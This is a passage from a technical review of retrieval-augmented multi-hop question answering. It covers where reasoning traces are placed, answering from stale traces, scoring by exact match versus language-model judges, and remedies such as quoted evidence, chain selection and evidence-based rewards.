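| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7 | 13.5 | 40.7 | 48.4 |

For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, putting the trace after the passages removed 60% to 91% of the separate call's advantage. Order mattered much less for gpt-oss-20b, particularly on HotpotQA, where it accounted for 7 of the 54 points. Most of that model's gain came from moving the trace out of its thinking block and changing the instruction, which the experiment did together.

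One possible reason why the thinking block matters is that models are worse at correcting text in their own turn of a conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

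If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average over 14 models without a thinking mode was 64.5%. That fits the gpt-oss-20b results, but position in the conversation seems to matter, as Tsui also cautions, rather than whether the model believes the reasoning is its own. Telling the model that the trace was its own earlier reasoning made it follow the passages more often, by 3.2 to 7.7 points (last column of the table).

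Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, offer a reason to put the trace before the passages. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text in order, so later words cannot change how it processed earlier ones. Suppose a collection lists the founders of 16 firms, and the question is about one of them. A reader who knows the firm beforehand needs to remember only one founder, while a reader who learns it afterwards must have remembered all 16. With S possible starting points, the worst-case memory needed is log₂ S bits if the starting point comes first and S × log₂ S bits if it comes last, or 4 bits against 64 for S = 16. The formula assumes a reader that cannot look back at the text. A transformer can, so Zou and Tang use the formula as a motivation and not as a prediction.

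They then ran larger models twice over very long inputs. In the second run, the models received the reasoning traces from five first attempts, placed either before or after the long text, with the question always at the end. Putting the traces before the text gave higher scores in 26 of 27 comparisons across three models and three benchmarks. On one task that requires following links through a long list, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 29.2% on its first attempt, 43.0% with the traces after the text and 81.8% with them before it. These tests did not involve conflicts between the traces and the text, and the models could reason again before answering, so the result concerns accuracy. Like the conflict tests, it supports putting the trace before the passages.

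### Why deleting the trace does not reveal the problem

A common way to measure how much a model depends on its reasoning is to delete the reasoning and count how many answers change or become wrong. Li and colleagues did this on the same pairs, using the combinations in which the trace and the passages agreed. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, deleting the trace lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 92.0% when the model answered by continuation, and from 96.2% to 91.6% when it answered in a separate call. By this test, the two set-ups rely on the trace about equally. But when the trace and the passages conflicted, the model followed the passages in 24.0% of cases by continuation and in 78.0% with a separate call.

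The deletion test cannot distinguish a model that copies the trace from one that checks it against the passages. In ordinary use, the trace and the passages support the same answer, so both models give the same output. When the input held only gold passages, the value of the trace differed between the set-ups by at most 4.7 points across all three models and both benchmarks.

Deleting the passages can mislead in the same way, by understating how much the model uses them. When Li and colleagues removed the trace from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input, 23.9% of its answers changed. When they removed all the passages and kept the trace, only 6.9% changed, because the trace already contained the passages' answer. When the trace and the passages disagreed, the model followed the passages more often than not.

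### What the answering step uses

Li and colleagues split each trace from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, which answered by continuation, into its final line and everything before it. The final line of an Ardell trace might be "so she was 56". The scores are exact match on 2,000 questions per benchmark, with all the passages still in the input.

| Trace in the input | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
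|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Final line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except the final line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| None | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Trace from another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Scores with only the final line of the trace stayed within 2.0 points of scores with the whole trace. On HotpotQA, the earlier steps without the conclusion helped the 4B model very little. The 14B model could still use them, probably because the steps before the last line often contain the answer or come close to it. An unrelated trace gave far worse results than no trace, even though the passages alone contained enough information to answer the question.

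A wrong conclusion in the trace therefore often makes the answer wrong. Li and colleagues took questions that the four smaller Qwen3 models had answered correctly and replaced the right answer in the trace with the title of a distractor paragraph. In the Ardell example, this would mean writing the chairman's name wherever the trace names Maren. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of the answers became wrong, although the gold passages were still there, and in 27.5% to 41.8% of the edited cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the step closest to a gold sentence made only 5.4% to 16.3% of answers wrong. A wrong name does more harm because it looks like a finished result, while the rest of the trace or the passages can fill in for a missing step.

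Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found a similar dependence on the stated answer in larger models of 32 to 671 billion parameters. They used no retrieval. Each model reasoned about a problem in mathematics, programming or science and then had to answer immediately from an altered copy of that reasoning. The table gives results for the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss on a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

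| Change to the reasoning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Lines in random order | 90.9 |
| All letters removed, leaving numbers and symbols | 90.0 |
| All letters removed and lines in random order | 83.3 |
| The correct answer masked wherever it appears | 73.3 |
| All digits and the correct answer masked | 0.0 |
| A false answer added three times as often as the true one | 91.3 |

Shuffling the lines lowered scores by less than half a point in mathematics. Chen and colleagues state that this holds in all three fields, but their own results for programming show losses of 2.5 to 9.6 points, so the claim is only partly true outside mathematics. The zero for masked digits is less informative than it looks because hiding every digit also hides every possible answer.

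The last row seems to contradict the swapped-names result, where a wrong answer in the trace did great harm. The difference is probably that Chen and colleagues added the sentence "Thus answer: 123." to reasoning that still contained the true answer and the calculation behind it, while Li and colleagues removed the true answer altogether. An answering step may be able to ignore a wrong conclusion when the correct one is nearby, but it has trouble when the trace offers only the wrong one. This is still a guess, because the models and tasks also differed.

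Many pipelines use one model to reason and another to answer. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) tested 28 such pairs on arithmetic, science and common-sense questions. The first model rewrote its own correct reasoning to add a serious but subtle error and leave out the final answer. On questions the second model could answer alone, the corrupted reasoning made between 28% and 49% of its answers wrong, depending on the benchmark. So an error in the intermediate steps can spread even when there is no wrong final answer to copy.

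The harm depended mostly on which model had written the reasoning. On one arithmetic benchmark, corrupted reasoning from Phi4-Reasoning misled the answering models 77% of the time, compared with 15% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a retrieval pipeline, because the answering models had no passages to check and were prompted to use "the logic provided". Annotators also agreed that 227 of 1,000 sampled corrupted traces were incoherent, so confusion may have caused some of the wrong answers.

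### Good evidence helps most before the trace exists

If the answering step mostly uses the conclusion, better passages should help more when the model receives them before writing that conclusion. Li and colleagues compared exact-match scores on MuSiQue under three conditions. In the first, both steps received all the paragraphs. In the second, only the answering step was limited to the gold paragraphs. In the third, both steps were.

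| Model | All paragraphs in both steps | Gold only in the answering step | Gold only in both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.6 | 33.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 39.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.9 | 37.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 49.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, removing the distractor passages before the reasoning step gained 12.0 points, compared with 4.5 for removing them afterward. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-4B gained more than the other models from removing distractors after reasoning. They were also the only two that often left the reasoning trace empty, in which case the answering step had to work from the passages itself.

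The same pattern holds when the first attempt had no useful evidence. Li and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b only distractors and collected 1,578 HotpotQA questions that it got wrong under both set-ups. They then supplied the gold paragraphs but kept the old trace. Continuation corrected 4.1% of the answers and a separate call corrected 32.4%. When the model instead wrote a new trace from the gold paragraphs, the two set-ups performed almost the same, correcting 49.8% and 49.7%.

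Rewriting the trace also worked better on ordinary failures, where the model had seen all the paragraphs and still answered wrongly. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, writing a new trace from the gold paragraphs corrected 18.3% of these errors, while removing the distractors only at answer time corrected 8.9%. In both tests the gold paragraphs came from the benchmark's labels, so fewer errors would be corrected with a real retriever.

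### Asking the model to check, or to reason again

Li and colleagues tried two ways to keep Qwen3-14B from relying on an outdated trace. In the first, they kept the trace in the thinking block and had the model answer straight after it. They added an instruction to the prompt to check each reasoning step against the evidence and to answer from the evidence if the two disagreed. In the second, they started a new reasoning call that presented the old trace as earlier notes that might be outdated or wrong. The table covers the HotpotQA cases where the trace and the evidence conflict. Its token counts include 68.1 for the original trace.

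| Method | Follows the old trace (%) | Follows the passages (%) | Tokens written per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2 | 14.1 | 76.8 |
| Continuation with an instruction to verify | 73.6 | 12.9 | 77.0 |
| New reasoning with the trace as notes | 4.4 | 86.6 | 145.4 |

The instruction had no useful effect, apparently because the set-up left the model no room to follow it. The model wrote only about nine tokens after the trace, enough for a short answer but not for a check.

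Letting a model write more before it answers may not be enough to stop it repeating a mistake, however. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, ran a similar test on models that read images. After a model had reasoned about a picture, they replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer, and added a sentence to the model's own reasoning such as "Wait, let me check the image again". The model could then write as much as it liked. Accuracy for the largest model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with thinking on, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. When the request to look again came in a new message from the user, accuracy recovered to 85.4%. Accuracy fell further when more of the old reasoning stayed in the input, and larger models did no better.

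In Tsui's tests, by contrast, adding the word "Wait" after a wrong answer removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average. Those errors were in simple sums or short solutions, which the model could recheck from the text just before. In the image test, the model had to go back to the original source, which is closer to what an answering step must do with passages. Neither study used retrieved documents, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a new call is a safer way to trigger a check than a reminder inside the old reasoning.

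Reasoning again has a cost when the old trace was right. On the HotpotQA combinations where the trace and the passages agreed, Qwen3-14B scored 90.1% with new reasoning and 93.7% with a separate answer call. Suppose a share c of questions involves a conflict in which the passages are correct. The expected accuracies are then

separate call: 93.7 × (1 − c) + 60.1 × c

new reasoning: 90.1 × (1 − c) + 86.6 × c

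On these figures, new reasoning is more accurate than the separate call only if more than about one question in eight involves a conflict (c ≈ 0.12). On MuSiQue, where the separate call handles conflicts worse, the threshold is about one in twenty. When nothing changes between the two steps, conflicts should usually be rarer than that, and the separate call is also cheaper.

### Answering steps that reason anew

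The comparisons between continuation and a separate call depend on the answering step being brief. If it can write freely, it may solve the problem again, and then its score no longer measures what it took from the summary. Li and colleagues found that answers were brief in the conflicts with gold passages alone. The median answer had 4 to 5 tokens under both set-ups, and at most 0.9% of continuation answers continued reasoning.

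Chen and colleagues removed the reasoning completely on the mathematics problems and asked for an answer. When the models could write freely, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.3% right and OLMo-3.1-32B got 28.3%. When forced to answer immediately, both scored zero. With the original reasoning in place, the two ways of answering gave almost identical scores, so a test using only intact reasoning would not show that models writing freely can solve some of the problems without it.

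Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave a second model longer and longer portions of a first model's reasoning on competition mathematics to find when it could answer correctly. When the second model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the correct number had appeared in the reasoning. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the number appeared. The second model mostly copied the answer from the text when it had to respond at once, but built on the text when it could keep reasoning.

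Writing an explanation before answering can also move the answer away from the trace. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the conclusion at the end of a model's thinking on multiple-choice questions and compared its immediate answer with the one it gave after a written explanation. On graduate-level science questions, the explanation changed the answer in about 30% of cases for most of the six models, 51% for the smallest and 16% for QwQ-32B. QwQ answered with the altered conclusion only 19.5% of the time, averaged over both ways of answering, so a model does not always copy the last line. However, the thinking still contained the original argument, which a model could return to. In the conflicts built by Li and colleagues, the traces supported the outdated answer throughout.

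An answering step that writes an explanation first is therefore partly a second reasoning step. It can correct a wrong summary or introduce a new error. If such a pipeline answers 57 to the Ardell question when its summary concluded 56, the mistake arose in the answering step, and improving the summary would not fix it.

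## When is a wrong short answer only a matter of wording or scoring?

An answering step can take the right conclusion from the summary and still be marked wrong for stating it in an unexpected form, because benchmarks usually compare its output word for word with a short reference answer. A different prompt or scoring method might fix such errors, but better evidence or reasoning would not.

### Right and wrong answers under three scores

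Suppose the Ardell summary correctly concludes that the founder was 56, and the reference answer is "56". The table shows how different outputs score on three metrics. Li and colleagues, who compared continuation with a separate answer call, use exact match, F1 and "Contains", which accepts any answer that includes the reference as whole words.

| Output | Exact match | F1 | Contains | Would a reader accept it? |
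|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 years old | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ilse Maren was 56 when the bridge opened | 0 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Fifty-six | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 56 or 57 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| In her fifties | 0 | 0 | No | No, too general |
| Ilse Maren | 0 | 0 | No | No, an intermediate entity |
| 57 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

None of the three scores separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A correct date can also score 0 because of its format. Against the reference "4 September 1874", the answer "September 4, 1874" scores 0 on exact match and 1 on F1, while "1874-09-04" scores 0 on both.

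Neither "In her fifties" nor "Ilse Maren" answers the question, though both can look like wording problems because they agree with the summary. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026), GPT-4.1 sorted the errors that GPT-4.1-mini made on MuSiQue. The first type listed was an answer that is too general or otherwise not the one requested, such as "Oxygen" when the question asks for a chemical symbol, or a county when it asks for a district. An answer counted as correct if it matched exactly or if GPT-5 judged it equivalent, so a mere rewording should have passed. Adding advice on the most common errors to the prompt raised accuracy on 500 test questions from 74.25% to 77.30%.

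### How much of the error is wording?

Prompt wording can affect scores more than system design. *Reasoning Court* (Wu and Cardie, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 HotpotQA questions without passages or a reasoning step. With the prompt "Provide an answer to the question", exact match was 0% and F1 was 11.1%. When the prompt asked for a short answer without explanation, exact match rose to 28.4% and F1 to 41.8%. The second prompt presumably gave the model no additional knowledge. A 34-word answer that contains a two-word reference in full has an F1 of 4/36, or about 11%.

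Wu and Cardie's own system has two agents that search and reason separately, and another model call that picks or writes the final answer. It reached an exact match of 42.2%, 13.8 points above the concise baseline. Asking for brevity had gained twice as much. Using the concise baseline makes the comparison fair in this respect, but the final call also prefers the shorter of two equivalent answers, so some of its benefit may come from wording.

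Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMAPG*, used Llama3-70B to answer questions from MultimodalQA, a benchmark that draws on images and tables as well as text. They examined a random sample of the answers with an exact match of zero and judged 27% "mostly correct", meaning that the answer differed from the reference only in details such as number format, date format or symbols. Another large group contained the whole reference answer plus extra words, so the share that a reader would accept is probably higher. The system's exact match was 59.1%, so if the sample represents all its failures, the "mostly correct" answers alone lowered its score by about 11 points (0.27 × 40.9).

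The choice of score also changed the ranking. Hu and colleagues' system scored higher than PERQA on F1 (70.6 to 67.8) but lower on exact match (59.1 to 62.8). PERQA was trained for the task, and Hu and colleagues attribute their system's lower exact match to its lack of such training, which also teaches a model the style of the reference answers.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now replace exact match with a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the system's answer and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". Some run the judge only on answers that fail exact match, which appears safe. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a Qwen2.5-32B judge scored 171,228 answers and never rejected an exact match. Answers it accepted without an exact match made up 32.0% of the total.

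*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with human labels on 1,288 answers from eight models to questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The correlation with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 with a pass mark of 0.5. Among language models used as judges, the best, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.65. *AB-RAG* (2026) recommends F1 as a fairer score than exact match for wordy models, but on this evidence F1 solves only a small part of the problem.

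The 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is, because the labelled sample seems to contain too many exact-match failures. None of the labelled answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched exactly, although that model's exact match was 61.0% on one of the four datasets and 34.2% on another.

Even so, the two kinds of score differ greatly for the same models. The table shows results on 1,124 HotpotQA questions, with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge. The models reasoned step by step over the supplied passages.

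| Answering model | Exact match | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.8 | 32.2 | 75.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 |

Exact match largely measured how briefly each model answered. Gemma 2 9B led Qwen 2 72B by 18 points on exact match but trailed it by 2.8 points on the judge's scores. Mixtral had the lowest exact match of the five models but beat two of the others on the judge's scores.

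Judges also make errors. Ho and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B was too lenient with lists of occupations, where its correlation with human labels fell to 0.35. Asked which profession two men shared, one model listed five, including the right one, "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the annotator rejected it. The correlation was 0.90 for numerical answers, so the judge would probably grade "fifty-six" correctly.

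Scores also depend on the judge, so those from different judges are not comparable. Mistral 7B's answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA scored 46.7 with the Qwen judge and 65.7 with the Mistral judge. Bias towards a model's own answers was small in most cases, but larger for Llama 3.1 8B. In 5.8% of exact-match failures, it accepted its own answer while six other judges rejected it. The figure was below 1% for the other three models in that test.

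A judge instructed to trust the reference answer cannot correct for a wrong one. Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of the 200 questions they sampled for labelling because the reference was wrong. The overall rate of wrong references is probably lower, because their sample overrepresented exact-match failures, which are more likely to have wrong references.

A common check on a judge is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with people beyond what chance would produce:

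κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mo and colleagues, who traced missing facts hop by hop, also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge final answers, so that "Nolan" would count as "Christopher Nolan". They report a kappa of 0.840 on 200 examples. They report the same kappa for their judge of retrieved facts, which agreed with people on 92% of 200 examples, split evenly between the two verdicts. With an even split, chance agreement is 50%, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. Both kappas may therefore come from a single test, in which case nobody has checked the judge of final answers separately.

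More recent evidence also supports the use of model judges. In *ListQA* (2026), the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, with a kappa of 0.793, and was slightly stricter.

### Broken formats

A mistake in extracting the answer from a model's output can look like a reasoning error. In an experiment in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the prompt asked for possible answers separated by vertical bars, with the likeliest first, and the scoring program kept only the first. Llama-3.1-8B often wrote the name of a thing, a bar, and then the requested value, such as a drug's name followed by its dose. The program kept the drug and discarded the dose. The model scored 14.0 this way and 27.5 when the program read the whole answer. The extracted answers alone made it look as if the model was stopping at an intermediate entity.

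One way to prevent broken formats is constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would violate a fixed format while the model is writing. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested whether it helps a model correct itself. Qwen3-8B answered a HotpotQA question, and a program checked the answer against the reference. If the answer failed, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong and tried again, up to five times in all. In one version the note was free text. In the other, constrained decoding forced the model to pick one of five error classes and add a correction rule:

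- retrieval focus: starting from the wrong passage, such as the one about the Ardell firm's later chairman
- bridge failure: finding the passage that names the founder but not picking out Ilse Maren
- hallucination: using a birth date that no passage contains
- inference error: having the right dates but subtracting wrongly
- formatting mismatch: reaching 56 but writing it in the wrong form

Zhou chose 100 questions, 55 that the free-text version could solve on a second to fifth attempt and 45 that it could not. The free-text version answered 50 of the 100 correctly and the constrained version 38. The constrained version missed 23 questions that the free-text version got right, and got 11 right that the free-text version missed. This difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.059).

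The forced notes were also poor diagnoses. In 96 of the 100 cases, the model's first note attributed the failure to formatting, and for 58 questions the model repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. Zhou had already used a judge to remove questions that failed only on wording, so most of these diagnoses were probably wrong. The model used about 4,000 thinking tokens on average on questions lost under the forced format, compared with 2,850 on those that both versions solved.

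The forced format did help when wording was the problem. One question asked over how many centuries people had built a certain dwelling, and the reference answer was "three centuries". The model answered "Three". In its free-text note, it recognised that the answer was right and only the phrasing differed, but it answered "Three" again on the next attempt. The forced note contained the exact string to write, and the next attempt passed.

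In another case, a scoring error misled self-correction. The question was which band has more members, Lawson or American Music Club, and the reference answer was Lawson. On its second attempt, the constrained version answered "Lawson" in the required form, but the log recorded a failure, perhaps because the program did not extract the answer properly. The model then wrote a note arguing that American Music Club probably has more members. It succeeded on the third attempt only by disregarding that note.

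Self-correction with free-text notes therefore got half of these hard questions right, but the program told the model after each attempt whether its answer matched the reference. A working system has no reference answer. Zhou also did not test retrying without a note, so the notes may have contributed little. Zhou constrained only the notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether forcing the final answer into a fixed format would lower accuracy.

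### How the score affects claims about splitting

Exact match combines two things, the share of answers that are right and the share of those that have the expected form:

exact match = P(right) × P(expected form | right)

Suppose a single call and a two-step pipeline both answer 70% of questions correctly. The wording matches the reference in 60% of the single call's correct answers and in 80% of the pipeline's, because the pipeline's answering step is prompted to be brief. Exact match is then 42% for the single call and 56% for the pipeline. The pipeline seems to be 14 points better, although it answers no more questions correctly.

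An answering step that reads only a summary may also write shorter answers simply because its input is shorter. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, answers grew longer with more retrieved passages, and exact match and F1 fell. The answers still contained about the same share of the reference's words, so they were no less correct.

*RAGU* (2026) reports that differences in prompts distorted a comparison of systems that retrieve from a graph of facts. When each system used its default prompt, HippoRAG 2 led on every benchmark, but it was the only one whose default prompt already produced brief answers. When every system used a prompt that forced a single direct answer, RAGU's own system became competitive on simpler factual questions. HippoRAG 2 kept its advantage on questions that require following a chain of facts, so that part of its lead was real.

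The brief prompt also made the other systems less accurate on the hardest multi-hop benchmark, probably because it kept the models from reasoning before they answered. A fair test should therefore let the single call reason at any length and limit only the length of its final answer.

Loose scoring has the opposite weakness, because it rewards long answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* first counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference anywhere, and used the same rule to train part of its system. The system learned to write longer answers, and 435 of those that passed had more than six words, compared with 32 for a plain model reading the same kind of material. Under a strict rule, its score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the baselines changed by only a few points. The remedy was to run every method's long answers through the same extraction program before strict scoring. Because that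 extraction is itself a small answering step, a study of splitting reasoning from answering has to apply it to the single call as well.

A judge distorts a comparison less if its error rates are the same for every system. If it rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, the measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). With both rates at 5%, a true lead of 10 points appears as 9. The ranking can change only if the error rates differ between systems, for example because the judge is more lenient with long lists.

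In the conflict tests by Li and colleagues, answers were equally short under both set-ups, so brevity cannot explain why the separate call followed the passages more often. But when they had Gemma4-E4B continue from a placeholder instead of a reasoning trace, 15.1% of its MuSiQue answers ran past 120 characters, and all of those were scored as wrong. On HotpotQA the share was 2.3%. Part of the measured benefit of reasoning on MuSiQue therefore comes from the trace helping the model finish with a short answer. The separate call's small lead over continuation on ordinary questions could also come from slightly different phrasing.

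## Which changes reduce unsupported statements, and at what cost?

Training a model to ground its reasoning in the passages raised both accuracy and support, but rewarding support directly added only about two points to each. Filtering out doubtful claims raised support the most but left many questions unanswered. Running several reasoning chains raised accuracy, as did making a careless agent open a passage before answering, but the studies of these two changes did not measure whether they improved support. Earlier sections covered searching again for a missing hop, calculating in code and reasoning afresh over the evidence.

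The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a quotation. A quotation proves that a sentence exists, but the conclusion may still not follow from it. The other remedies have similar gaps, and the last column of the table lists an Ardell fault that each could miss.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Support for claims | Main cost | A fault that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a sentence for every hop | Effect not isolated | Quotations are nearly always genuine, but may not support the conclusion | One extra sentence of output per hop | The chairman's birth date, quoted exactly from passage 4 |
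| Run several chains and choose | Up 3.2 points (F1) on MuSiQue, less elsewhere | Not measured | Up to three times the model calls | Three chains that all take the chairman for the founder |
| Reward supported reasoning in training | Usually up slightly | Up slightly | Training, but no extra calls afterwards | The right age, based on a birth date from memory |
| Filter claims by score | Not measured | Up strongly | Many unanswered questions | "The founder was born on 2 May 1881", which closely resembles passage 4 |
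| Require the agent to open a passage | Up 3 to 9 points at low reasoning effort, flat or down at medium | Not measured | 10% to 46% more retrieved text | Opening passage 1, then guessing the birth date |

### Quoting a sentence for every hop

In SupportChain, Gu's pipeline that answers one sub-question at a time, the model must copy a sentence from a passage before it writes each answer. It then labels the sentence "explicit" if the sentence states the answer or "implied" if the sentence only suggests it. The input to the final call marks answers with implied support as likely but not stated directly. For the Ardell question, "Ilse Maren ran Corran Steel in its early years" would be implied support for Maren as the founder.

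A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the passage, without another model call. On the three standard benchmarks, 95.6% to 99.0% of the quotations matched the passage word for word. On MuSiQue, 88.6% of questions had a finished chain in which every quotation matched, and their average F1 was 64.4, compared with 23.8 for the rest. A missing or altered quotation is therefore a useful warning, but many chains with exact quotations still gave wrong answers. Gu's ablations kept the quotations and changed other parts of the chain, so it is unclear how much the quotations improve accuracy.

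An answer can be wrong even when its quotations are genuine. One MuSiQue question asks where Mary's betrothed was born. SupportChain correctly identified Joseph, but then answered "Fairview, Kentucky" and quoted a sentence about the birth of Jefferson Davis. Another question asks for a man's paternal grandmother. The plan included a sub-question about the father's wife instead of the father's mother, and the chain answered it with genuine quotations. Comparing each quotation with its claim could catch the first mistake but not the second, because the error was in the sub-question.

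Stricter checks test whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it. For legal citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) has a model check that the quoted words appear on the cited page and then, separately, that the page supports the specific claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) classifies the ways a clinical claim can go beyond its quotation. The claim may add a point that the quotation does not make, drop a hedge, widen the group of people concerned, or turn an association into a cause. Under that scheme, "Maren founded Corran Steel" would be an unsupported addition if the quotation says only that she ran it.

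Numbers need their own rule. In the fact-checking system of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a program accepts a numerical comparison only if the comparison gives a quoted value and a time period for every input. A rule like this would stop a model from using a birth year that no passage contains, but not from answering 57, because 1931 and 1874 both appear in the passages and the mistake is in the formula.

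### Choosing among several chains

Running the pipeline more than once helps if the runs make different mistakes and the system can identify the more reliable run. Gu's full method merges four runs: a single reading of the top five search results, the standard chain, and two chains whose plans are modeled on plans that worked for similar training questions.

Each chain gets an estimated reliability r between 0 and 1, from a formula known as logistic regression:

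r = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of 16 features of the run

The features include whether every hop produced an answer, whether the last hop's answer agrees with the final call's, whether the quotations are genuine, and how highly the search ranked the passages. Gu set the weights using training questions with known answers, and 100 questions were enough. The estimate requires no model call. The single reading has no chain to inspect, so its reliability estimate is the share of training questions it answered correctly.

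Ratings are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that about 70% of the chains rated 0.7 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups chains by rating and averages the gap between rating and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. It was 7.0 points on MuSiQue, 6.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.8 on HotpotQA, so the ratings were fairly close to actual accuracy.

The system then groups runs that gave the same answer and calculates the answer's support S:

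S = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

If two runs with reliability 0.3 each agree, their combined reliability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, less than that of a single run with 0.8. A majority vote would still pick the two weak runs' answer. On MuSiQue, voting reached an F1 of 59.6, no better than a single chain (59.8), while choosing by support reached 63.0. Asking the model to choose after reading all the chains reached 59.8.

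Voting scored lower partly because of how Gu implemented it. The vote returns the wording of the first run in the winning group, which is often the single reading. For one question, that reading produced a long text naming both candidates, so the program put all four runs in one group and returned that text. When Gu merged the standard chain with two random repeats, support still beat voting, but by 1.8 points instead of 3.4.

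The support formula assumes that runs fail independently, but four runs of the same model do not. Support therefore overstates the chance that an answer is right, with a calibration error of 15 to 25 points. On the question about Mary's betrothed, all three chains answered "Fairview, Kentucky" with a reliability of 0.34 each, which gave a combined support of 1 − 0.66³ = 0.71. In the single reading, the model replied that the text did not mention the answer, but that reply had a support of 0.46, so the system returned "Fairview, Kentucky".

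Choosing among the runs also cannot help when every run is wrong, which happened for 27.7% of MuSiQue questions and 52.4% of those with four hops. Always choosing the best of the same four runs would have scored 69.6 on MuSiQue, so better selection could add at most 6.6 points.

The full method used about 23,200 tokens per MuSiQue question, more than three times the number for a single chain. Stopping as soon as support reached 0.6 roughly halved the number of calls, to 8.8, with no loss of accuracy. The system could also decline to answer when support is low. F1 was 84.7 on the half of MuSiQue questions with the highest support, but the other half would go unanswered.

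Gu measured whether the answers were right, not whether the passages supported them. Leaving the quotation features out of the reliability estimate did not lower F1 on any of the three benchmarks. The most useful features recorded whether the chain finished and whether it agreed with its final answer, and both can be true of a chain that is about the wrong person.

### Rewarding notes that support the answer

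Another approach is to change the model itself. In *EviNote-RAG*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write notes on retrieved passages before answering, marking key facts with one symbol and uncertain facts with another. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The score includes an evidence reward from a small separate model that judges whether one text implies another. For the question "What is the largest planet in the solar system?", that model receives the final note and the claim that Jupiter is the answer. A note stating that Jupiter is the largest planet earns a reward near 1, while a note stating only that Jupiter is a planet earns little. The total is then:

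- 1 plus the evidence reward, if the format and the answer are right
- 0.1 plus the evidence reward, if the answer is wrong but the note has the proper format and marks
- 0 otherwise

Dai and colleagues built the system in stages, starting from Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search and answer. The table shows F1 on 500 questions per benchmark. PopQA consists of single-hop questions.

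| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, no notes | 0.464 | 0.280 | 0.274 | 0.498 |
| Compulsory summary | 0.423 | 0.334 | 0.274 | 0.472 |
| Optional summary | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.280 | 0.500 |
| Optional notes with marks | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.317 | 0.524 |
| Notes with marks and evidence reward | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.336 | 0.491 |

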